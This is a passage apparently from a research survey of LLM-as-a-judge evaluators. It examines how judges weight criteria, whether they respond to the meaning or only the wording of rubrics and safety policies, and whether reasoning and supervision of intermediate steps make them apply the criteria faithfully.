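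Across the collection, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs that chose the same winner. The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes two of the 21 judges, which had severe position bias, and counts a comparison only if both judges gave a consistent answer in both orders, which happened about 22% of the time. On single readings, agreement falls to 69.5%. Agreement is also lower on some of the most important attributes. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on which answer was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer, where chance would give about 50%.

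To estimate priorities, the researchers fitted a set of weights to each judge's overall choices:

*p*(judge prefers A) = σ(*b* + Σ_*k* *w*_*k* *d*_*k*)

Here *d*_*k* is 1 if the judge found more of attribute *k* in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. The constant *b* allows for a general leaning towards A or B, and σ again maps the sum to a probability. Weights fitted to separate halves of the data were very similar for the same judge, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. The weights still differed between judges when the researchers gave every judge the same attribute readings, so judges seem to have stable and distinct priorities.

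Differences in priorities may not be the larger source of disagreement between judges, though. The fitted model predicted a judge's choices with 82.2% accuracy using that judge's own weights and attribute readings, 79.9% using another judge's weights, and 73.9% using another judge's readings. Cao and colleagues warn that the two swaps are not equal in size, so the figures don't rank the causes, but they also don't support the idea that judges read the attributes the same way and differ only in how they weight them.

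### Setting the weights from outside

If a judge's priorities are separate from its perception, a developer should be able to replace the priorities. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute readings and learned new weights for them from the reference labels in each dataset, a method they call reweighting. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of that gain came from a sample of RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the new weights could improve agreement just by penalising length and formatting. Without RM-Bench, the gain was 3.99 points.

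For four judges, they also compared reweighting with putting a rubric in the prompt. Both methods used the six attributes with the largest learned weights for the given judge and dataset.

| Judge | No adaptation | Rubric in the prompt | Reweighting, same six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
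| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

The rubric helped every judge, and reweighting helped three of them more than the rubric did. However, the rubric only listed the attributes, while reweighting had learned how much each one counted. The result shows that weights carry useful information that a list leaves out. It doesn't show whether a judge would use the same weights if the prompt stated them, which is what a developer writing criteria for a tutor would most want to know.

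Naming the attributes also moved one judge's priorities closer to those learned from the labels and another's further away. On a scale where 100 means a judge's fitted weights match the learned weights perfectly, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 51 to 72 with the rubric, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 59 to 54 even as its accuracy improved.

Fine-tuning is another remedy, but with 256 labelled pairs per dataset, reweighting beat it on all four judges, by 1.5 to 5.4 points. With all the training labels, typically about 2,100 per dataset, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. A school with its own idea of good tutoring is more likely to have a few hundred labelled comparisons, where reweighting did better, than a few thousand.

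### What a role description would have to state

Suppose a judge scores the two replies to the garden problem from 0 to 1 on "teaches the method" and "saves time". The full solution, A, shows its working, so it gets 0.4 for teaching and 1.0 for saving time. The hint, B, gets 0.8 and 0.2. If *t* is the weight on teaching and 1 − *t* the weight on saving time, A's lead is

(0.4 − 0.8) *t* + (1.0 − 0.2)(1 − *t*) = 0.8 − 1.2*t*

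B wins only if *t* is more than two-thirds. "You are assessing a maths tutor" does not give a value for *t*, so the judge has to supply one from its own idea of tutoring. Even "teaching matters more than saving time" implies only that *t* is above 0.5, and at 0.6 the full solution still wins by 0.08. A description that put *t* between 0.7 and 0.9 would support B, because every weighting in that range favours it.

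Few people would put numerical weights in a role description, but they can state a strict priority instead, such as that saving time counts only between replies that teach equally well. That priority supports B without any weights. As Pan and colleagues acknowledge, it also falls outside the formula for supported verdicts, because no amount of time saved can make up for worse teaching. For the colleague checking an answer key, the description could reverse the priority.

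The result also depends on the judge's scores. If the judge gave the full solution 0.8 for teaching, the two replies would tie on that criterion and A would win under either rule. A description of a tutor's role therefore also has to define what counts as teaching the method, including whether it is enough for the pupil to read the worked steps.

### Whether the view explains the safety results

The safety policies that Alloula and colleagues altered left no trade-offs for the judges to resolve, so silent value completion can't explain why the judges changed too few verdicts. It also can't explain why they changed more under neutral labels, since any gap in the policy would exist under both sets of labels.

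A defender of the view could say that nobody had settled whether the written policy takes priority over the judge's own standard of safety. If that were the gap, adding a sentence that says the policy prevails should change more verdicts. RewardAnything's standing instructions do something similar by putting the principle above general preferences. But if a judge has to be told that its instructions take priority over its training, the defender's view is hardly different from the view that trained-in preferences win.

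Results from tests with several criteria fit the third view better. In Jia and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 was less accurate when the criteria were mixed, and RewardAnything could do badly when given a list of objectives without priorities. Neither result proves that the judges fell back on their own priorities, because longer and more mixed instructions are also harder to apply. The two views can both be right, one about cases where the judge resists explicit criteria and the other about cases where the criteria are incomplete.

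### The cost of fixing weights in advance

The easiest trade-off rule is to count every criterion equally. Judges that check rubric items one at a time typically do this, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). The rule is explicit, but it can be a bad one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the correct answer, Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping items cause a similar problem because they reward the same quality more than once.

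Weights learned from data can also make judges less accurate. Reweighting lowered average accuracy on the hard questions in JudgeBench from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi-K3, the strongest judge there, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. That dataset supplied only 463 training pairs for 87 weights, so some of the loss may be overfitting. But a strong judge can also work out which answer is right, and a weighted sum of qualities loses some of that information. Weights learned for one purpose may not suit another. Cao and colleagues found that picking the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another.

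*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) objects more generally that principles such as avoiding harm do not specify how they should be weighed against each other in borderline cases, so someone has to interpret them case by case. A judge with *t* fixed at 0.8, for example, would keep rewarding hints after hints had failed, even though Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators preferred the full solution at that point. The developer could write an exception for that situation, but only if they anticipated it.

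A developer can instead state a range of weights and leave the remaining cases undecided. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people scored pairs of answers on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. With no stated weights, the scores decided 78.0% of comparisons, and the result differed from the rater's choice in 0.9% of those where the rater had also picked a winner. Requiring each weight to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 decided another 2.5% of comparisons, but these added verdicts differed from the raters' choices 3.9% of the time. A different range, which let safety weigh more than the other criteria, did not decide the 238 comparisons in which safety was the only criterion that went against the majority.

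Inferring people's weights from their choices was less reliable. On MultiPref, Pan and colleagues used up to four of each rater's earlier choices to infer that rater's permitted weights. Of the 106 verdicts this added, 16 (15.1%) were wrong. For two of the 80 raters, no set of weights fitted even those few choices.

Letting the judge set the trade-off in each case avoids fixing it too early, provided the judge states its premise. If the judge explains that it preferred the full solution "because it saves the pupil time", rather than just answering "A", a teacher can see what to correct in the criteria.

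## Whether judges respond to the meaning of criteria or to their wording

A judge that follows its criteria changes its verdict when their meaning changes and keeps it when only the wording does. Suppose a judge compares two tutoring replies to a pupil who is working out a garden's dimensions, one giving a hint and the other the full solution. If the school's criterion says that a tutor must not reveal the dimensions, the judge should prefer the hint. It should still prefer the hint if the school rewords the criterion to say that a tutor must leave the dimensions for the pupil to find. If the school instead says that a tutor must reveal the dimensions, the judge should prefer the full solution.

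A test needs to check both that verdicts stay the same when criteria are only reworded and that the right verdicts change when the meaning changes. A judge that ignores its criteria would pass the first check, and a judge that reacts to any edit would partly pass the second by accident. Some reliability measures don't separate changes in wording from changes in meaning. The risk score in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, for example, rises when verdicts shift under a stricter rubric, even though a stricter rubric should change some verdicts.

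### Keeping the verdict when only the phrasing changes

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* sets out three principles for a judge that reads a log of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were safe under a written policy. Rewording the policy should not change the verdict. Making the policy more lenient should change verdicts from unsafe to safe. Any remaining instability in the verdicts should be limited to cases where people also disagree.

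The researchers tested the principle about rewording by having a language model rewrite a six-rule policy on matters such as fraud and sharing a user's data. Some rewrites switched between active and passive sentences, some used synonyms, and some moved exceptions to the front. Three people compared rewrites with the originals on six points, including the strength of the obligation, the exceptions and the default verdict in doubtful cases. They accepted 97% at the first attempt, and the researchers had the rest redone until all three agreed. But one published example replaces "authorization" with "consent", which changes the meaning, because an employer can authorise the release of a record without the employee's consent. A few of the verdicts that changed after rewording may therefore be defensible.

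The rewrites had a statistically significant effect on three of the four small judges, at 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts after subtracting the share that changed between identical runs. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the study, changed slightly fewer verdicts after rewrites than between identical runs.

Moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect on two of the small judges, changing 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the rerun rate. In one log, an agent rewrote a public-health article and posted it on a blog. DeepSeek labeled the log safe in three runs under the original policy and again under a rewrite that changed only the sentence structure. When the exceptions came first, it labeled the log unsafe because the agent had not checked whether it had permission to use the text.

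Sensitivity to wording also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the small judges under the first policy (1.1%) but the most affected under a second policy with a different structure (6.1%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. A developer would therefore have to test a judge on the criteria it will use.

The evidence on the third principle is weaker. The researchers call a flip unreasonable if it follows a rewrite that kept the meaning, on a log that people labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. Such flips made up 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's total. That share is the only reason it scored 0.54 out of 1 and was labelled "fragile". But the share is not corrected for random variation, and GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts after rewrites than in reruns, so wording may not have caused the flips.

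Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested whether the grammatical form of a criterion changes a judge's verdict. They wrote 12 criteria for someone helping a person in distress, such as asking about the person's situation before giving advice, in four forms each. One form stated the requirement plainly, and another expressed it as a negation. The other two limited the requirement, either with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") or with the matching exception. If a judge reaches different verdicts under two forms that mean the same thing, at least one verdict must be wrong.

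With English criteria, six low-cost models gave different verdicts on the plain and negated forms in 12.1% of cases, and on the condition and exception forms in 11.0%. With Korean criteria, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. These rates include some random variation. Claude drafted the materials and nobody reviewed them before the test, so the two forms in some pairs may not mean exactly the same thing. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model that ran with reasoning, was inconsistent in at most 3.5% of the constructed cases.

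One Korean criterion required the counsellor not to finish without summarising. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the counsellor had summarised, but then marked the criterion as violated. It had read the conversation correctly and applied the rule backwards. Tests that reverse a criterion often do so by adding a "not", so the same error there could look like a refusal to follow the reversed criterion, even if the judge had no preference against it.

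A high score, like the label "unsafe", has a usual meaning that can interfere when the criteria define it differently. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the scoring scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and left the descriptions of quality unchanged. It then converted the scores back and compared them with those from the normal scale. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement between the two scales was more than 2 percentage points lower than agreement between two identical runs. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the run was repeated, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%.

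Six of the seven judges were least affected when checking a summary's facts against the source and most affected when rating its coherence or relevance. If the same holds for tutoring, "contains the garden's dimensions" would be a safer criterion than "guides the pupil well".

### Changing the verdict when the policy becomes more lenient

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tests the principle about leniency with a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of harm. The strict policy uses phrases such as "must not" and "any", and the lenient one uses "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly". Each judge assessed 200 logs under both policies.

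| Judge | Changes between identical runs | Excess changes after equal-meaning rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient | Directional ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 1.00 |

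These judges respond to a policy's meaning, though wording also affects the small judges. Even for Gemini, which has the narrowest gap, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as rewrites that kept the meaning. The researchers conclude that judges react about as strongly to such rewrites as to real changes, but their own figures suggest otherwise.

The directional ratio is the share of changed verdicts that moved the expected way:

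*R*_dir = *N*(unsafe → safe) / [*N*(unsafe → safe) + *N*(safe → unsafe)]

GPT-5.4-mini changed 122 verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, so its directional ratio is 122/123, or 0.992. The ratio excludes verdicts that stayed the same. If 100 logs should go from unsafe to safe and a judge changes only 30 of them, its directional ratio is 1.00, but its required-flip rate is 30%. A ratio of 0.99 or more is therefore compatible with Alloula and colleagues' finding that judges change too few verdicts when a safety policy changes.

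Under the paper's definition, the amount of change should also be proportional to the change in policy. But the paper gives no way to calculate the right amount, and its summary score uses only the ratio. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek both get the maximum score, although Claude Haiku changed 64 verdicts and DeepSeek changed 141 on the same number of logs.

The human labels give a rough idea of how many flips the judges missed. The benchmark has a strict and a lenient label for each log. Where the two labels differ, and a flip seems necessary, the four small judges changed between 34% and 78% of their verdicts. Where the labels agree, and no flip seems necessary, they still changed between 30% and 68%. Claude Haiku's rates were almost the same in both groups (34.0% and 31.3%). The people who labelled the logs used the benchmark's own standards, not the policies the judges saw, so these rates don't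 measure exactly how often the judges made the flips their policies required. They do show that a judge can have a near-perfect directional ratio and still miss many flips and make many unnecessary ones.

The policies may also have made the test easy. Under the strict one, judges were to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one, they were to lean towards "safe". A judge could get a high ratio by following these instructions and ignoring the rewritten rules. Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as unsafe, so their judges had to apply the policy to each subject.

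### Changing the verdict when the criterion is reversed

Reversing a criterion is a more demanding test than relaxing it. Before reversing any criteria, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested how well a criterion's text alone predicts the verdict. It used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Four models wrote answers, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict these verdicts from the criterion, without the conversation or the answer.

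The classifier's balanced accuracy on criteria kept out of training ranged from 80% to 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Guessing would give 50%. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

This result doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few answers from a small model will state the right starting dose of a second-choice drug, but most will be polite. Similarly, a criterion that describes a mistake may contain the word "fail", and a good answer will rightly not meet it. The researchers recognised that difficulty could explain the result, so they also ran the reversals.

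The table shows the results of reversing either the criterion or the answer. Mistral-7B, another small model, wrote the reversals, and the researchers checked them by hand.

| Outcome | Criterion reversed, Gemma's answers | Criterion reversed, Llama's answers | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed as required | 16.8% | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| Verdict changed the wrong way | – | – | 17.8% |
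| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% | 21.7% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% | 22.7% |

The results for reversed answers suggest that this judge was poor at the task in general. It got both verdicts in a pair right 37.7% of the time, compared with 25% for coin tosses, and about 60% of its individual verdicts were right. It also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's output vary, and the researchers report no reruns of the same prompt. A judge that can barely tell a satisfying answer from a violating one will miss many required flips, whatever its own preferences.

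When the criterion was reversed and the verdict stayed the same, it was nearly always "not met", so the judge had failed the same answer on a criterion and on its opposite. This doesn't look like a preference for helpful answers. The judge may have been reacting to negative wording in the reversed criteria. It may also have been right in some cases, because an answer can fail two opposed criteria. If one criterion requires the answer to recommend a drug and the reversed one requires it to advise against the drug, an answer that doesn't mention the drug fails both. The manual check may not have caught such pairs, since their meaning is reversed.

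The low flip rates are therefore good evidence that researchers should not trust Qwen2.5-7B with reversed medical criteria. They provide little evidence about whether a stronger judge would follow its default preference. For example, GPT-4.1 usually followed each of two opposed criteria in the test by Jia and colleagues.

### Clearer wording and human agreement

If wording affects verdicts, developers might hope to fix the problem by rewriting unclear criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this without human labels. Five judges applied a rubric to a sample of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the parts they disagreed on most. For comparison, it also rewrote the same number of other parts, chosen at random.

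On news summaries, the targeted rewrites raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.572 with the random rewrites, so the gain depended on which parts Claude rewrote. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The estimated difference in rank correlation was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain or loss is possible. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

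Disagreement between judges can show that a criterion is ambiguous, but not which reading its author intended. If a school's rubric says that a tutor should "guide the pupil", a rewrite might lead every judge to accept a worked solution as guidance, which the teachers may not have meant. The school could use the judges' disagreement to find the unclear criterion and then ask teachers how to resolve it. (Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, which may have helped them to converge on its reading.)

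Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits can pass validation on a benchmark and still shift a judge's verdicts on other kinds of requests.

### An experiment with rewrites and reversals

GPT-5.6-sol was tested on rewordings that kept the same meaning and on a more lenient policy, but not on reversed criteria, while the model that was tested on reversed criteria, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old. To settle whether judges respond to meaning or wording, researchers would need to test current frontier judges on both same-meaning rewordings and reversed criteria, using the same items. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is a precedent because it includes both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not, but it edits the answer rather than the rubric.

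For the garden problem, the judge would see the same hint and full solution under several versions of the tutor's criterion. Some would forbid revealing the dimensions and others would require it, and each meaning would appear both with and without a negation. People would first confirm which versions mean the same, and the researchers would keep the usual controls for flawed criteria, answer order and random variation. If the judge's default is the full solution, the possible explanations predict different results:

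| Judge | Equal-meaning rewrites | Criterion that favours the hint | Criterion that favours the full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the meaning | No more changes than in reruns | Right | Right |
| Follows its default preference | No more changes than in reruns | Often wrong | Right |
| Can't tell the replies apart | No more changes than in reruns | About half right | About half right |
| Misapplies negations | Changes when a negation appears | Often wrong if negated | Often wrong if negated |

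One pair of replies would not be enough to show whether rewording the criteria changes a judge's verdicts. If 5% of verdicts change between identical runs, detecting an additional 5 percentage points of changes from rewording takes about 185 items, according to the sample-size formula in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* Detecting an additional 3 points, slightly less than the effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, takes about 477.

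## Whether reasoning before the verdict makes judges apply the criteria

A generative judge writes an assessment before its verdict, which is much of the reason to give it a role's criteria. A judge that has just written that a reply breaks the tutor's criteria by revealing the garden's dimensions should be less likely to pick that reply. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the criteria can come from people, another model or the judge itself, and the judge then works through them one at a time or all at once.

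This process can fail in three ways. The judge may write the wrong criteria, such as a rubric for the garden problem that rewards a complete answer and ignores what the pupil learns. It may have the right criteria but misapply them, for example by crediting the full solution with guiding the pupil. Or it may assess both replies correctly and choose the full solution anyway. The verdict is the same in all three cases, so a judge's accuracy doesn't show which failure occurred.

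### Judges that write their own criteria

DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes new principles for every request. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, the judge reads a request *x* and a set of answers *y*, and then generates two pieces of text:

*P* ~ *p*_θ(*x*, *y*)

*C* ~ *r*_θ(*x*, *y*, *P*)

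A single model, with parameters θ, writes the list of principles *P* and a critique *C* that uses them to score each answer from 1 to 10.

The researchers first trained the model on sample critiques, discarding any that gave a wrong answer the highest score. For some samples, they told the model in advance which answer was best, and noticed that it then sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning. When comparing answers, the model earned 1 if it gave its highest score to the answer the dataset labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The reward did not depend on whether the principles were sensible or the critique was true.

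In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had their judge first sort each task as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat tasks, the judge wrote a weighted rubric, justified the weights, compared the answers and named a winner. When a user asked about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It then marked down one answer partly for listing vision loss as a symptom. The paper presents this as a success, but sickle-cell disease can cause vision loss by damaging the retina, so the judge seems to have chosen a good criterion and misapplied it.

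For reasoning tasks, which include all mathematics, RM-R1 solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric, then compares the answers on correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. It would treat the garden problem as a reasoning task, and the hint would presumably lose because it contains no solution.

RM-R1 was also trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate assessments by stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to justify the answer already labelled as the winner. It then received a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't, much like DeepSeek-GRM.

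A judge that writes its own criteria can reintroduce its default preferences. Both judges see the answers before they write any criteria, so they can choose criteria that suit the answer they already favour. Their training also rewards whatever criteria reproduce the labels, which mostly reflect general preferences. A developer could add a tutor's criteria to the prompt, but neither reward would penalise the judge for adding "completeness, 30%" to its rubric.

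Judges scored modestly higher when they wrote their own criteria. In tests of the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 on RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 85.8% to 89.5%, and having the judge write rubrics or solutions before the verdict raised it to 90.1%. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks with principles and 67.5% without them.

The choice of principles seemed to matter more. On a set of difficult chat questions, Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with a filtered set written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8% in the same three conditions. However, Liu and colleagues had kept only the principles that led GPT-4o to the correct answer on these same questions, so the test favoured the filtered set.

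A judge's criteria may also change from one pair of answers to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this "situational preference". They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. When the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, contradictions between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. But a consistent judge can still have the wrong criteria, since one with a fixed rubric that rewards complete solutions would reject the hint every time.

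### Self-written rubrics compared with human ones

*RubricBench* tests how much the source of the rubric matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected 1,147 difficult pairs of answers from existing datasets. In many, the worse answer looks better because it is longer, more neatly formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items for each request without seeing the answers. Each judge then compared the answers in each pair without a rubric, using a rubric it had written from the request, and using the experts' rubric.

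| Judge | No rubric | Self-written rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics than with their own. Writing more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two of the experts' rubric items per request, far above its score with a complete rubric of its own.

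Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' items, and most of the items they produced matched nothing the experts had written. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. A tutor's hint could lose in the same way, because it also withholds a result the user requested.

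The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose many of these pairs for surface features that mislead judges. Two of the judges in the table scored well below chance without a rubric. The experts' items also include information about what people wanted from each request, which the judge would otherwise have to guess. The comparison is still relevant to a school, because a judge would also have to guess what the school considers good tutoring.

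RM-R1 writes its own criteria for chat tasks, and its written reasoning did not make up for poor ones. It scored 44.6% on these pairs, slightly below three reward models that output only numbers.

### Applying criteria that someone else wrote

Reasoning seems to help judges apply the criteria they are given. RewardAnything's accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 73.9% without reasoning, and on TradeoffBench three models almost never broke the trade-off rule once they could reason.

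In *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a judge sees an instruction, an answer and a single rubric item, and decides whether the answer satisfies the item. The benchmark has 3,486 such cases, with answers that models actually produced. On a subset, the researchers varied whether the judge gave its reasoning before the verdict and whether it checked the items separately or all in one pass. The table shows balanced accuracy.

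| Judge | All items, no reasoning | All items, reasoning | One item, no reasoning | One item, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 77.4% |

Reasoning added 7 to 9 points in every comparison. Checking items separately added about 12 points for GPT-4.1 and 8 for Qwen. Separate checking may also reduce the influence of a judge's overall preference on how it assesses each item, though the experiment did not test this.

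The way the researchers built the benchmark probably exaggerates the benefit of separate checks. Four models first checked each full list of items in one pass, and the researchers kept only the items on which the models disagreed, so checking everything at once had already proved unreliable for these cases. The correct labels also came from models that examined items separately and gave reasons, which may favour judges that work the same way. In a sample of 160 cases, people agreed with 85% of the labels.

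Three of the four judges did worse on items about a role or persona than on items overall. For example, gpt-oss-120b was right on 81.6% of role items and 86.2% of all items. GPT-4o did slightly better on role items (72.0%) than overall (71.2%). The researchers suggest that it is often unclear what counts as staying in a role. These items ask whether a model kept to its role, which is easier to specify than whether a tutor's reply was good teaching.

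Reasoning and separate checks both make a judge more expensive to run. Checking ten rubric items separately takes ten model calls instead of one, and the developer still has to decide how to combine the results. The benchmark doesn't single out items that conflict with the judge's default preference. Its results show that reasoning reduces misapplication in general, but this may or may not hold for an item that marks down a correct solution.

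### Verdicts that depart from the assessment

Even when given experts' rubrics, judges in *RubricBench* sometimes reached a verdict that their own assessment did not support. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could drop into a program. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every item, so the judge chose based on a quality that the rubric didn't mention. The paper gives these as typical failures but doesn't report how common they are.

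Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well a judge's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict. Judges compared answers from Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot requests. They rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall rating. The researchers fitted a single formula to each judge's ratings:

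*o* = β₀ + Σ_*j* β_*j* *f*_*j* + ε

Here *o* is the overall rating, *f*_*j* is the rating on criterion *j*, β_*j* is the best-fitting weight for that criterion, and ε is the part of *o* left unexplained. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the criterion ratings, in case the judge combined them nonlinearly. They measure how far the judge departs from its rubric by the share of variation in *o* that neither version explains.

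The judges' own ratings left 26.2% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With reasoning switched on, the unexplained share fell from about 61% to 52% for QwQ-32B, and from 87% to 71% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning therefore brought both models' verdicts closer to their own ratings, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

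Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject at hand, while the formula uses the same weights for every question. Suppose a judge decides half the questions purely on correctness and the other half purely on style, and the two ratings are unrelated and vary equally. The best formula gives each a weight of 0.5 and explains only half of the variation, although every verdict follows from the ratings. This matters less when the ratings are correlated, and Feuer and colleagues report correlations between criteria that were often above 0.93. But correlations that high suggest that the judges hardly distinguished one criterion from another, which is itself a problem.

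A low unexplained share wouldn't prove that the ratings determined the verdict either. A judge that chose the full solution first and then rated it higher on everything would also have an unexplained share near zero.

### Training the steps as well as the verdict

In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only the final verdict encourages this kind of rationalisation. They train a judge that writes criteria, says which answer is better on each and then names an overall winner. Under the usual reward, a judge that picks the winner by length and then says it is better on every criterion gets the same reward as one that assesses the answers properly.

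The STEP-GRM method supervises the intermediate steps. To improve the criteria, it uses a reference rubric that the judge is given only in training. The judge writes an assessment without the rubric, and the same model then calculates how likely each word would have been with the rubric. Training favours the words that the rubric makes more likely.

To check how the judge applies each criterion, the researchers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe. It sees the request, both answers and one criterion, and says whether A is better, B is better or they tie. It doesn't see the judge's other criteria or its overall choice, so it cannot copy them. The reward is

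*R* = *R*_out + *R*_crit + 0.2 *R*_fmt

where *R*_out is 1 if the overall winner matches the label and 0 otherwise, *R*_crit is the share of criteria on which the judge agrees with the probe, and *R*_fmt rewards a valid format. Suppose the judge favours A on all four of its criteria and A is the labelled winner. If the probe says A, A, B and tie, *R*_out is 1 but *R*_crit is only 0.5.

The researchers tested the judges on HelpSteer3, a dataset with written human feedback. They measured how closely each judge's criteria resembled those in the feedback. When a criterion matched, they also measured how often the judge favoured the right answer on that criterion.

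| Training | Correct overall winner | Similarity of criteria | Correct on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of sample assessments only | 72.8% | 30.2 | 58.6% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict only | 74.9% | 27.4 | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe's reward | 75.6% | 32.5 | 56.5% |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.2% | 28.8 | 63.4% |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.7% | 35.3 | 65.8% |

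Rewarding only the verdict made the judge better at picking winners but worse at the steps meant to lead to the verdict. This is the clearest evidence here that a judge's accuracy can improve while the quality of its assessment declines. The two additions had mostly separate effects. The reference rubric did more to improve the judge's choice of criteria, and the probe did more to improve how it applied them.

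Some caution is needed, because another language model turned the human feedback into reference criteria and did the scoring. The judges were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The probe learned from a larger model's assessments, and the researchers kept only those whose final verdict matched the label. If the larger model wrongly rated full solutions as good guidance for pupils, the probe could learn the same mistake.

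Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, base this kind of supervision on critiques written by people. They point out that with only two possible winners, a poor critique often leads to the right one by luck. Their training set has 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a label. A second model learns from the human critiques which points a good assessment should cover, and then marks each point in the judge's critique as correct, missing or wrong. The critique's score is

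*q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

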